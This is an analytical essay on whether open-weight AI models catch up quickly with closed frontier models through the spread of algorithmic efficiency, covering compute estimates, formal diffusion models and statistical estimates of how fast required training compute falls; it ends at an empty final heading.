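# Does the spread of algorithmic efficiency let open-weight AI models catch up quickly?

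## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a training method needs to bring an AI model to a given level of performance. Researchers keep improving it with better network designs and training procedures. The companies with the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own product or paid interface. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. Open-weight developers usually have much less computing power, but many people expect them to keep up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a "cat and mouse game" in which open-weight models match closed ones "in only a few months". A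 common explanation is that efficient methods spread from one developer to the next.

OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model, on 7 August 2025. On 24 April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro with open weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was by then eight months old. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about a seventh as many. Similarly, DeepSeek's updated R1 model matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch's capability scale three months after Sonnet's release in February 2025, with roughly an eighth of the computing. The best-known and most disputed example is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024.

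In steps, the argument that people draw from such cases is this:

1. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls quickly.
2. The methods behind that fall soon reach the followers, meaning the developers who arrive at a level after the leader.
3. Followers have enough compute to use those methods.
4. Therefore an open-weight model matches a closed one after a short lag, and at a low cost.

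The answer depends heavily on what counts as "quickly". A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach the leader's present level in a year if the compute requirement falls tenfold a year, or in a little over two years if it falls threefold a year. Premises 2 and 3 can only lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a follower who understood all of a leader's innovations on release day would still need to carry out a training run of perhaps three months.

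The conclusion also covers only a level that the leader has already reached, and the leader can use the same methods to go further. Epoch AI notes that if a technique helps both sides equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some followers answer that scarcity makes them more inventive. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI: "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", which pushed the company towards research and efficiency. That may well be true of Moonshot. But to draw level with the newest closed models this way, followers would have to find new methods faster than the leaders do, and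 premise 2 is only that they learn of the leaders' methods.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which the host of AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies incoming numbers by the model's parameters and adds up the results. That comes to one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two operations. The computer then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four operations.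 Two and four make six, and the usual estimate follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives this rule for language models, with an extra factor when developers train on the same data several times. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the model in the opening example uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch's database.

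DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the estimate uses only 49 billion because the model is a mixture of experts. Many of the layers in such a model contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them to process each token. The estimate counts only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token, because the others add no arithmetic. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the same training run would have needed about 33 times as much compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a more recent example with 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion active parameters, and a router that selects 16 of 896 experts.

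Mixture of experts is one of the efficient methods that the argument is about. It gives a developer a model that stores a great deal of knowledge but uses only as much computation as a much smaller one. Whoever runs the model still has to keep all of the experts in memory, and even at half a byte per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has.

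The formula works well for open-weight models, because anyone can inspect the parameters and the developers often state the number of tokens. For closed models both inputs are usually secret, so Epoch AI estimates compute from what is known of the hardware and the length of the run, from remarks about cost, or from the compute that models with similar benchmark scores needed. It labels an estimate "Confident" if the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 31. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, so the sevenfold saving in the opening example is a best guess. The true saving could be far larger, or there may be none. The saving for the older pair is somewhat more certain. Epoch infers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute from Anthropic's comments on what the model cost, and its range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶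 FLOP would put the saving between about 3-fold and 25-fold.

Estimates based on benchmark scores also rely on an assumed relation between compute and capability, so using them to measure that relation would be circular. Epoch AI advises excluding them from such analyses.

The six-fold rule also covers only part of how developers now make models. The DeepSeek calculation, 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, counts pre-training, in which the model learns to predict tokens across an enormous body of text. It omits post-training, in which the developer makes the resulting model useful. DeepSeek, for instance, first made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. It trained them on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists'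 output probabilities. This last step is distillation, in this case from DeepSeek's own models.

Omitting post-training hardly mattered when it took little compute, but it matters more now. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller training run partly to OpenAI's concentration on post-training. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. Many current models can "think" at length before they reply. According to the *DeepSeek-V4* report, the smaller V4-Flash gets reasoning results comparable to V4-Pro's when it has a larger thinking budget. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ a good deal in how much each answer costs the user, and a higher cost per answer can offset part of an apparent saving in training.

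### What an open-weight release contains

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, modify, and fine-tune (train further on new data). The developer usually keeps the training data and the full training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Licences also vary, and Epoch's database has separate classes for open weights without restrictions, with restricted uses, and for non-commercial use only.

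An open-weight release reveals more about how a model is built than about how its developer trained it. Anyone can see how many experts the model has and how its layers fit together. Outsiders can learn how the developer chose and cleaned the data, or the order of the training stages, only if the developer publishes those details, as DeepSeek does at length for some of its methods. All rivals, including the leaders, can then read what it publishes.

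### Three pairs of quantities

*Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. For example, GPT-5's level took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2025, and catch-up progress over the following year is the fall in that figure by August 2026. It can be measured from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. *Frontier progress* is the yearly gain that better algorithms give to the most capable models at a given compute budget, such as how much more OpenAI could get out of the same 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after another year of research. This is harder to measure because hardly anyone trains an outdated design at the largest current scale, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

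Catch-up progress and frontier progress can occur at very different rates. A follower knows that the target is reachable, may be able to train on the leader's outputs, and can tune a model to widely watched tests, all of which speed up catch-up without advancing the frontier. Some innovations are also scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which they cut the compute needed for the same performance, changes with the size of the training run. For example, Moonshot AI credits changes in design, training and data with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor K2, but a developer with a much smaller or larger budget could not assume the same factor. Premise 1 is about catch-up progress, so using a frontier rate instead will give the wrong lag.

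*Lag and capability gap.* The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind and scored 800 on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a given task by three, so the 460-point gap means the closed model's odds were about twelve times as high. A lag that can seem short may therefore accompany a large capability gap.

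If the best closed models improve at a steady pace, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the monthly improvement. When those models improve faster, the gap widens even if the lag stays the same. The same relationship holds for averages over several months. On Epoch AI's index, which uses different tests and a looser standard for a match, the lag averaged four months and the gap eight points in the first five months of 2026. A short lag is therefore not evidence that the gap is small.

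*Final-run cost and development cost.* The final-run cost is the price of the computing used in the single training run that produced the released model. To estimate it for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips (between 40,000 and 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip. Development cost is everything the developer spent to produce the model, including experiments, failed runs, staff and data. One can fall while the other rises. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

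The conclusion about cost could refer to the final training run or to development as a whole. A follower with good methods can do the final run cheaply, but its development cost also depends on how many of the leader's experiments it can skip. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing on experiments than on final runs. Comparing a follower's final run with a leader's whole research budget, as happened with DeepSeek-V3, confuses the two costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to that comparison in January 2025.

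### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Kind of evidence | Part of the argument | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | The step from premises 1–3 to the conclusion | Do followers gain on leaders when both get better methods? |
| Statistical trends across released models | Premise 1 | How fast has the compute for a fixed level fallen? |
| Controlled experiments on single innovations | Premises 1 and 3 | How much does a method save, and does it save as much in a small run? |
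| Traced cases of methods spreading | Premise 2 | How soon do followers learn what leaders know? |
| The accounts of DeepSeek-V3 | Conclusion, on cost | What did a follower's model cost, and what does the figure include? |
| Measurements of the lag | Conclusion, on time | How long do open-weight models take to draw level? |

The argument's premises do not include distillation, in which a developer collects a closed model's answers in bulk and trains on them. A developer can do this without learning how the leader built the model, so Epoch AI treats it as a separate route from copying methods. If distillation accounts for most of the catch-up, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability would still fall and the lag would still be short, so neither measurement can distinguish distillation from the spread of methods. The difference matters because a leader can do little about a method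 that has already spread, but it can limit distillation by keeping its best models to itself or selling them only to selected customers.

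## Formal models of how efficiency gains reach followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of how efficiency gains affect both leaders and followers. The model shows what follows from efficiency alone, and includes no growth rates or forecast.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The model begins with the money *i* that a developer spends on computing. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts dollars into arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts operations into performance, so

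performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same *i* gives higher performance each year. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text, and "capability" for the real-world problems a model can solve. A capability may appear suddenly as performance rises.

On a graph of performance against spending, progress moves the curve to the left and upwards. The leftward move is the *access effect*, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance because it costs less. The upward move is the *performance effect*, which gives every developer more performance for the same budget. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, almost anyone could afford that classifier, and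 a laboratory that still had $1,000 could train a better one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large compute investor who wants to advance the frontier, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can train such a model. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor can after another, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor's models perform well above the threshold.

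Every developer's performance rises with investment along the same curve, so the largest investor discovers each new capability first, even without better ideas or staff. An efficiency gain that everyone shares can't change this order unless performance has a ceiling. Smaller developers catch up where little is left to gain, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

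The illustration assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Spending has grown fastest among the largest investors. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leaders have also stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Both changes widen the leader's advantage. Open-weight releases reduce it, because the individual no longer has to wait until training becomes affordable. Once one follower reaches Capability X and publishes the model's parameters, everyone with enough hardware to run the model has that capability.

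This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter most of these first, which leaves a "critical period" before malicious or irresponsible actors can get them. They do not say how long this period lasts. During it, developers can test for the danger and warn governments, and governments can restrict what an attacker would need, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Developers can also use their stronger models for defence, such as finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That may fail where attack is easier than defence. For example, even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one. Pilz and colleagues advise against speeding up diffusion, and single out the publication of a model's parameters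 as immediate and irreversible.

### How long a follower has to wait

A rough length follows from three numbers. Suppose the leader reaches some level with a training run of C operations, and that

- the follower's budget on that day is C/k, so k is the size of the compute gap;
- the compute needed for the level falls by a factor g each year, which is catch-up progress;
- the follower's compute budget grows by a factor h each year.

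After t years the level needs C/gᵗ operations, and the follower can afford C × hᵗ/k. The follower draws level when the two are equal:

C × hᵗ / k = C / gᵗ

(g × h)ᵗ = k

delay = ln k / (ln g + ln h)

C has dropped out, so only the ratio between the budgets matters. Published estimates of g run from 3 to 60 a year, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, expects about 20. With these values the formula gives the following delays, in months:

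| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | k = 10, flat budget | k = 10, budget grows 2.5× a year | k = 100, flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| 20× | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| 60× | 7 | 6 | 13 |

A hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of the gap, k. A growing budget shortens the delay by nearly a year when efficiency improves slowly (g = 3), but by only about a month when it improves quickly (g = 60).

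*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same calculation in chips. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. It also estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. A follower with a flat dollar budget therefore has h = 1.3, which cuts the 25 months to 20.

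The formula holds only under some generous assumptions, and the first is that methods spread instantly. If they reach the follower d months late and its budget is flat, the whole delay grows by d. A six-month wait for the leader's methods turns 25 months into 31, which hardly changes the picture, but it turns 7 months into 13. The faster algorithms improve, the more a leader gains from secrecy. (Some caution is needed here, because an estimate of g taken from followers' own releases may already include part of the wait.)

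The formula also treats capability as a single scale. A follower may match the leader in one field and trail in others, so the delay can differ by field. Pilz and colleagues give early examples of small finance and coding models that outperformed GPT-4 in their niches but scored far below it on general tests.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the leader trained efficiently. If the leader used twice the compute needed at the time to reach its capability level, the follower has only a fivefold gap to close, and at g = 3 the delay falls from 25 months to 18. A critic of Scher's estimates argues that Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency when they trained Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. If so, catching up with those models would be weak evidence of how quickly followers can catch up with a more efficient leader.

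The delay for later levels also depends on the leader's spending. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the follower reaches each later level after the same delay. If the leader's budget grows faster, k rises and so does the delay.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the pursuit differently, and without instant diffusion. The follower gains ground each month from its own research, at a rate a, and from the leader's knowledge, at a rate proportional to the capability gap. If δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and the leader advances at a steady rate ν, the gap settles at

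(ν − a) / δ

At that distance, what the follower learns from the leader exactly offsets the leader's faster research. A follower that relies on diffusion can therefore keep pace indefinitely, but it won't catch up unless its own research is faster than the leader's. Even a leader that stops is hard to catch, because the follower has less to learn as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it.

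### The "meek models" simulation

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), a group at MIT, argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that large budgets eventually stop mattering much. They compare a leader with a "meek" developer who never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations, but the leader's spending then grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Effective compute, which accounts for these gains, therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and about 14-fold for the leader.

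Gundlach and colleagues measure the result by loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. The part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks as C grows, but more and more slowly. The leader gets close to 1.7 early and then has little left to gain, while the meek developer's loss keeps falling.

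With these parameters, the difference in loss rises to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. Murray's article for MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at "roughly five years", later than the paper's formula gives. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the scaling law, and with an older one the paper puts it at about ten years.

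The paper calls the years of large advantage a "governance window", much like the critical period of Pilz and colleagues. Murray quotes Lynch on what comes after: "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." But in the simulation, the meek developer's lag in years grows without limit. Its model is about five years behind the leader's after ten years and nearly ten years behind after twenty. The difference in loss disappears only because later improvements barely lower the loss.

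An open-weight developer such as DeepSeek can raise its spending, unlike the simulation's meek developer, and so can do better than the simulation suggests. But the simulation also gives the meek developer every new algorithm immediately and for free.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real models, with mixed results. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens closed much of the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. That comparison holds the price of running a model fixed, not the cost of training it. When they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, and they called the data inconclusive.

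A harder problem is that models with equal loss can differ considerably in capability, because loss captures little of what happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

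Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks more highly of the measure. He proposes it as a common yardstick for comparing developers in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Neither view makes loss a full measure of what a finished model can do, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result still holds with reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

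### Which measures converge

A year later, much of the MIT group asked in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) which measures of performance would show the same convergence. They called a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero even though their effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and "mighty" if some gap remains forever.

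Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers improve until they are close to the ceiling and neither can pass it. A measure without a ceiling, if it grows reasonably smoothly, is meek only if it rises more slowly than log(log C). For example, suppose effective compute C grows 14-fold a year for the leader and 4-fold for the follower. Log C then rises linearly for both, but faster for the leader, so the gap in log C widens every year. The gap in log(log C) settles at a constant, so a measure has to rise even more slowly for the gap to close.

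| Measure | Behaviour as compute grows | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Falls towards a floor | Closes |
| Share of benchmark questions answered correctly | Rises towards 100% | Closes |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | Rises towards 100% | Closes |
| Playing strength in games with no known ceiling | Rises as a power of compute | Widens |
| Reliability, counted in "nines" (99%, 99.9%, …) | Rises with the logarithm of compute | Widens |
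| Length of task a model can complete | Rises as a power of compute | Widens |

The same ability, such as playing chess, can appear on both sides of this table. A cheap phone can now beat any chess champion, so extra computing power makes no difference against human opponents, though it may still decide a game against another chess program.

Benchmark scores and reliability also both measure the error rate, ε. Fogelson and colleagues derive this connection from the scaling law. If a model must get all T tokens of an answer right, its error rate is roughly T times the loss above the floor. That part of the loss falls as a power of compute, so each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Once ε is small, halving it hardly changes a score out of 100, but it still raises log(1/ε), which measures the number of nines of reliability, by the same amount as every earlier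 halving.

Other work suggests that capability has an underlying scale without a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one estimate of capability and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On such a scale, the gap between leaders and followers grows with the ratio of their training compute and stays constant if that ratio does.

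### Whether convergence on a benchmark matters

Suppose a follower's model makes twice as many errors per step as the leader's. At first the leader's model is right 99.5% of the time and the follower's 99%. Some years later, they are right 99.95% and 99.9% of the time. The gap on a test of single steps has shrunk from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05, and most people would consider the two models equally good on that test.

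Suppose both models are given a long job in which every step has to succeed. At the start, the leader has an even chance of finishing a job of 138 steps, and the follower one of 69. Later the figures are about 1,386 and 693. The leader still has an even chance of finishing jobs twice as long as the follower's, but the difference has grown from 69 steps to 693. Real models can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so actual figures will differ, but a near-tie on short questions does not imply a near-tie on long work.

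Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that this horizon and training compute have grown at about the same rate. Fogelson and colleagues extend the trend for a leader, and for a meek developer who starts level with it in March 2023 and then follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants imply these results:

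| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's success on four-hour tasks | 87% | 99.9% |
| Meek developer's success on four-hour tasks | 41% | 92% |
| Leader's time horizon | 37 hours | about 14,000 hours |
| Meek developer's time horizon | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |

Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Still, the success rates and the horizons come from the same trend, and someone who saw only the four-hour tasks would conclude that the meek developer had nearly caught up. The table also shows that a gap that closes in the long run can first widen for years, since the gap on four-hour tasks is close to its widest in 2028.

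Convergence on a benchmark is therefore good evidence of convergence on work that resembles it. A company that needs four-hour jobs done, and checks each one, would have little reason to pay for the leader's model in 2033. Pilz and colleagues give the example of voice control with a fixed list of commands, where recognising rarer words adds nothing. The same is probably true of some dangerous capabilities. If a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a better model adds little to the harm, so the waiting time in the delay formula matters more than the leader's remaining advantage.

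It is weak evidence about work where longer projects or higher reliability continue to add value, and even weaker evidence about work where models compete directly. Pilz and colleagues note that a very small lead can decide who wins in trading or litigation. The same may be true of a cyberattack against an active defender.

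## Statistical estimates of how fast the required compute falls

How long a follower has to wait depends heavily on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Published estimates of g range from less than 2 to about 60, partly because poor data make them noisy and partly because the studies measure different things. The early studies cover image recognition and text prediction, while the recent ones cover general capability and include at least some of the gains from post-training.

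### Image recognition and text prediction

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. They found a faster fall in translation. The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, appeared in 2017 and needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system, a fall of about 4-fold a year.

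The method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that its estimates can vary about tenfold with the choice of test and threshold. An early network can reach an easy target with slightly more compute, so later networks seem to save little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes nearly all the improvement look algorithmic. Developers trying to catch up with today's leaders aim at hard targets, so the AlexNet figure is a poor estimate of how much compute they can save.

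Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a regression instead of retraining old models. They gathered results from about 200 papers, added some evaluations of their own, and ended up with 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023. The results give each model's loss on standard collections of text. Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

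loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To add algorithmic progress, they assumed that a model published t years into the period behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really does:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

The fit can separate the effect of size (α and β) from the effect of date (p and q) because the data include models of different sizes from the same year and models of similar size from different years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(p+q) each year. In the preferred fit this factor is about 2.7, which is the source of the often-quoted "3× a year". At that rate the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3× to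 1.8× a year).

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten best together give a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The fit covers only pre-training, and it counts better data as better algorithms because the equation doesn't separate the two. The trend implies a saving of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but nobody has observed a saving that large over a long period, and the dataset contains no direct example of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues say their work offers no compelling evidence that an extremely small model could now match a much larger one.

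### When compute and algorithms improve together

Developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the regression can give biased estimates because it treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. Some have better ones, and each developer decides how much data and compute to use with its own algorithms in mind.

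If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression underestimates algorithmic progress. It has no measure of algorithm quality, so it attributes part of the algorithms' effect to data. The regression can also overestimate progress. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and can release a leading model with a modest amount of data, while xAI falls short even with a massive amount. Data then appears to have little effect, and the regression attributes too much to algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates, with true progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

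There is some evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the data give a β of about 0.37, but the regression gives only about 0.04. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that it could be nine times too high, which would turn an eight-month halving time into one of about six years. Whitfill adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

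The objection matters less for followers than for forecasts of the frontier. Followers want to know how little compute is now needed to reach a given level of performance, and they can see that from released models without knowing how much of the saving came from algorithms.

### Fitting capability to compute

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to get around the problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. Their equation is

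C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their combined benchmark scale and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To find k, they looked for families of models that a developer had trained at different sizes with the same algorithms and data, so that only compute could explain why one model in a family was better than another. They had enough data for three families, all generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the required compute fell about sixfold a year.

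Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. With the same rise in b, required compute falls 4.4× a year if k is 0.20 and 12× a year if k is 0.12. The headline figure for the whole industry is based on twelve models from one company. When Ho, Denain and colleagues did the full calculation for each model family separately, they got 4× from Llama 2 and 20× from Llama 3.1, with confidence intervals that together run from 1× to 50×. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

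Other ways of separating compute from algorithms give different estimates from the same benchmark data. Fitting one line through all the models, regardless of release date, raises k to 0.22 and lowers the estimate to 2.7× a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the line attributes all of the improvement to compute. A regression that includes the release date gives 20× a year, but Whitfill's objection applies to it.

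The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes this assumption based on experiments.

### The least compute that reaches each score

A more direct method is to find the model that has reached each score with the least compute. Scher used this method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, published in December 2025, taking compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks.

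For each threshold (a score of 5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher took the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a straight line through these record-setters, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in required compute. The fall was between about 9× and 26× at seven of the twelve thresholds, and ranged from 2× to 30,000× at the other five. The median was 16×, and an average that gave more weight to thresholds with more record-setters was 57×.

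The median is safer than the weighted average, which is inflated by a single threshold. The 30,000× result comes from the threshold of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025, after a very large training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, but algorithms had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without this threshold, the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×, while the median stays at 16×. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and found a median of 10×, with a range from 2× to 400×, but they considered the method unreliable. They point out that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fall of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold.

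Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, Scher compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its training compute was 1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, came out seven and a half months later. It did better on the tests with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven times less. At 60× a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well.

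But the newer model is a reasoning model and writes about seven times as many tokens to answer the same questions. By Scher's figures, running the whole index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Use had therefore become about eleven times more expensive, while training had become eleven times cheaper. Prices vary a lot between providers, so it is partly luck that the two factors match. Longer answers don't explain the whole saving in training, though, because the base models were also about equally capable before any training to reason.

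### What critics say about the 60× figure

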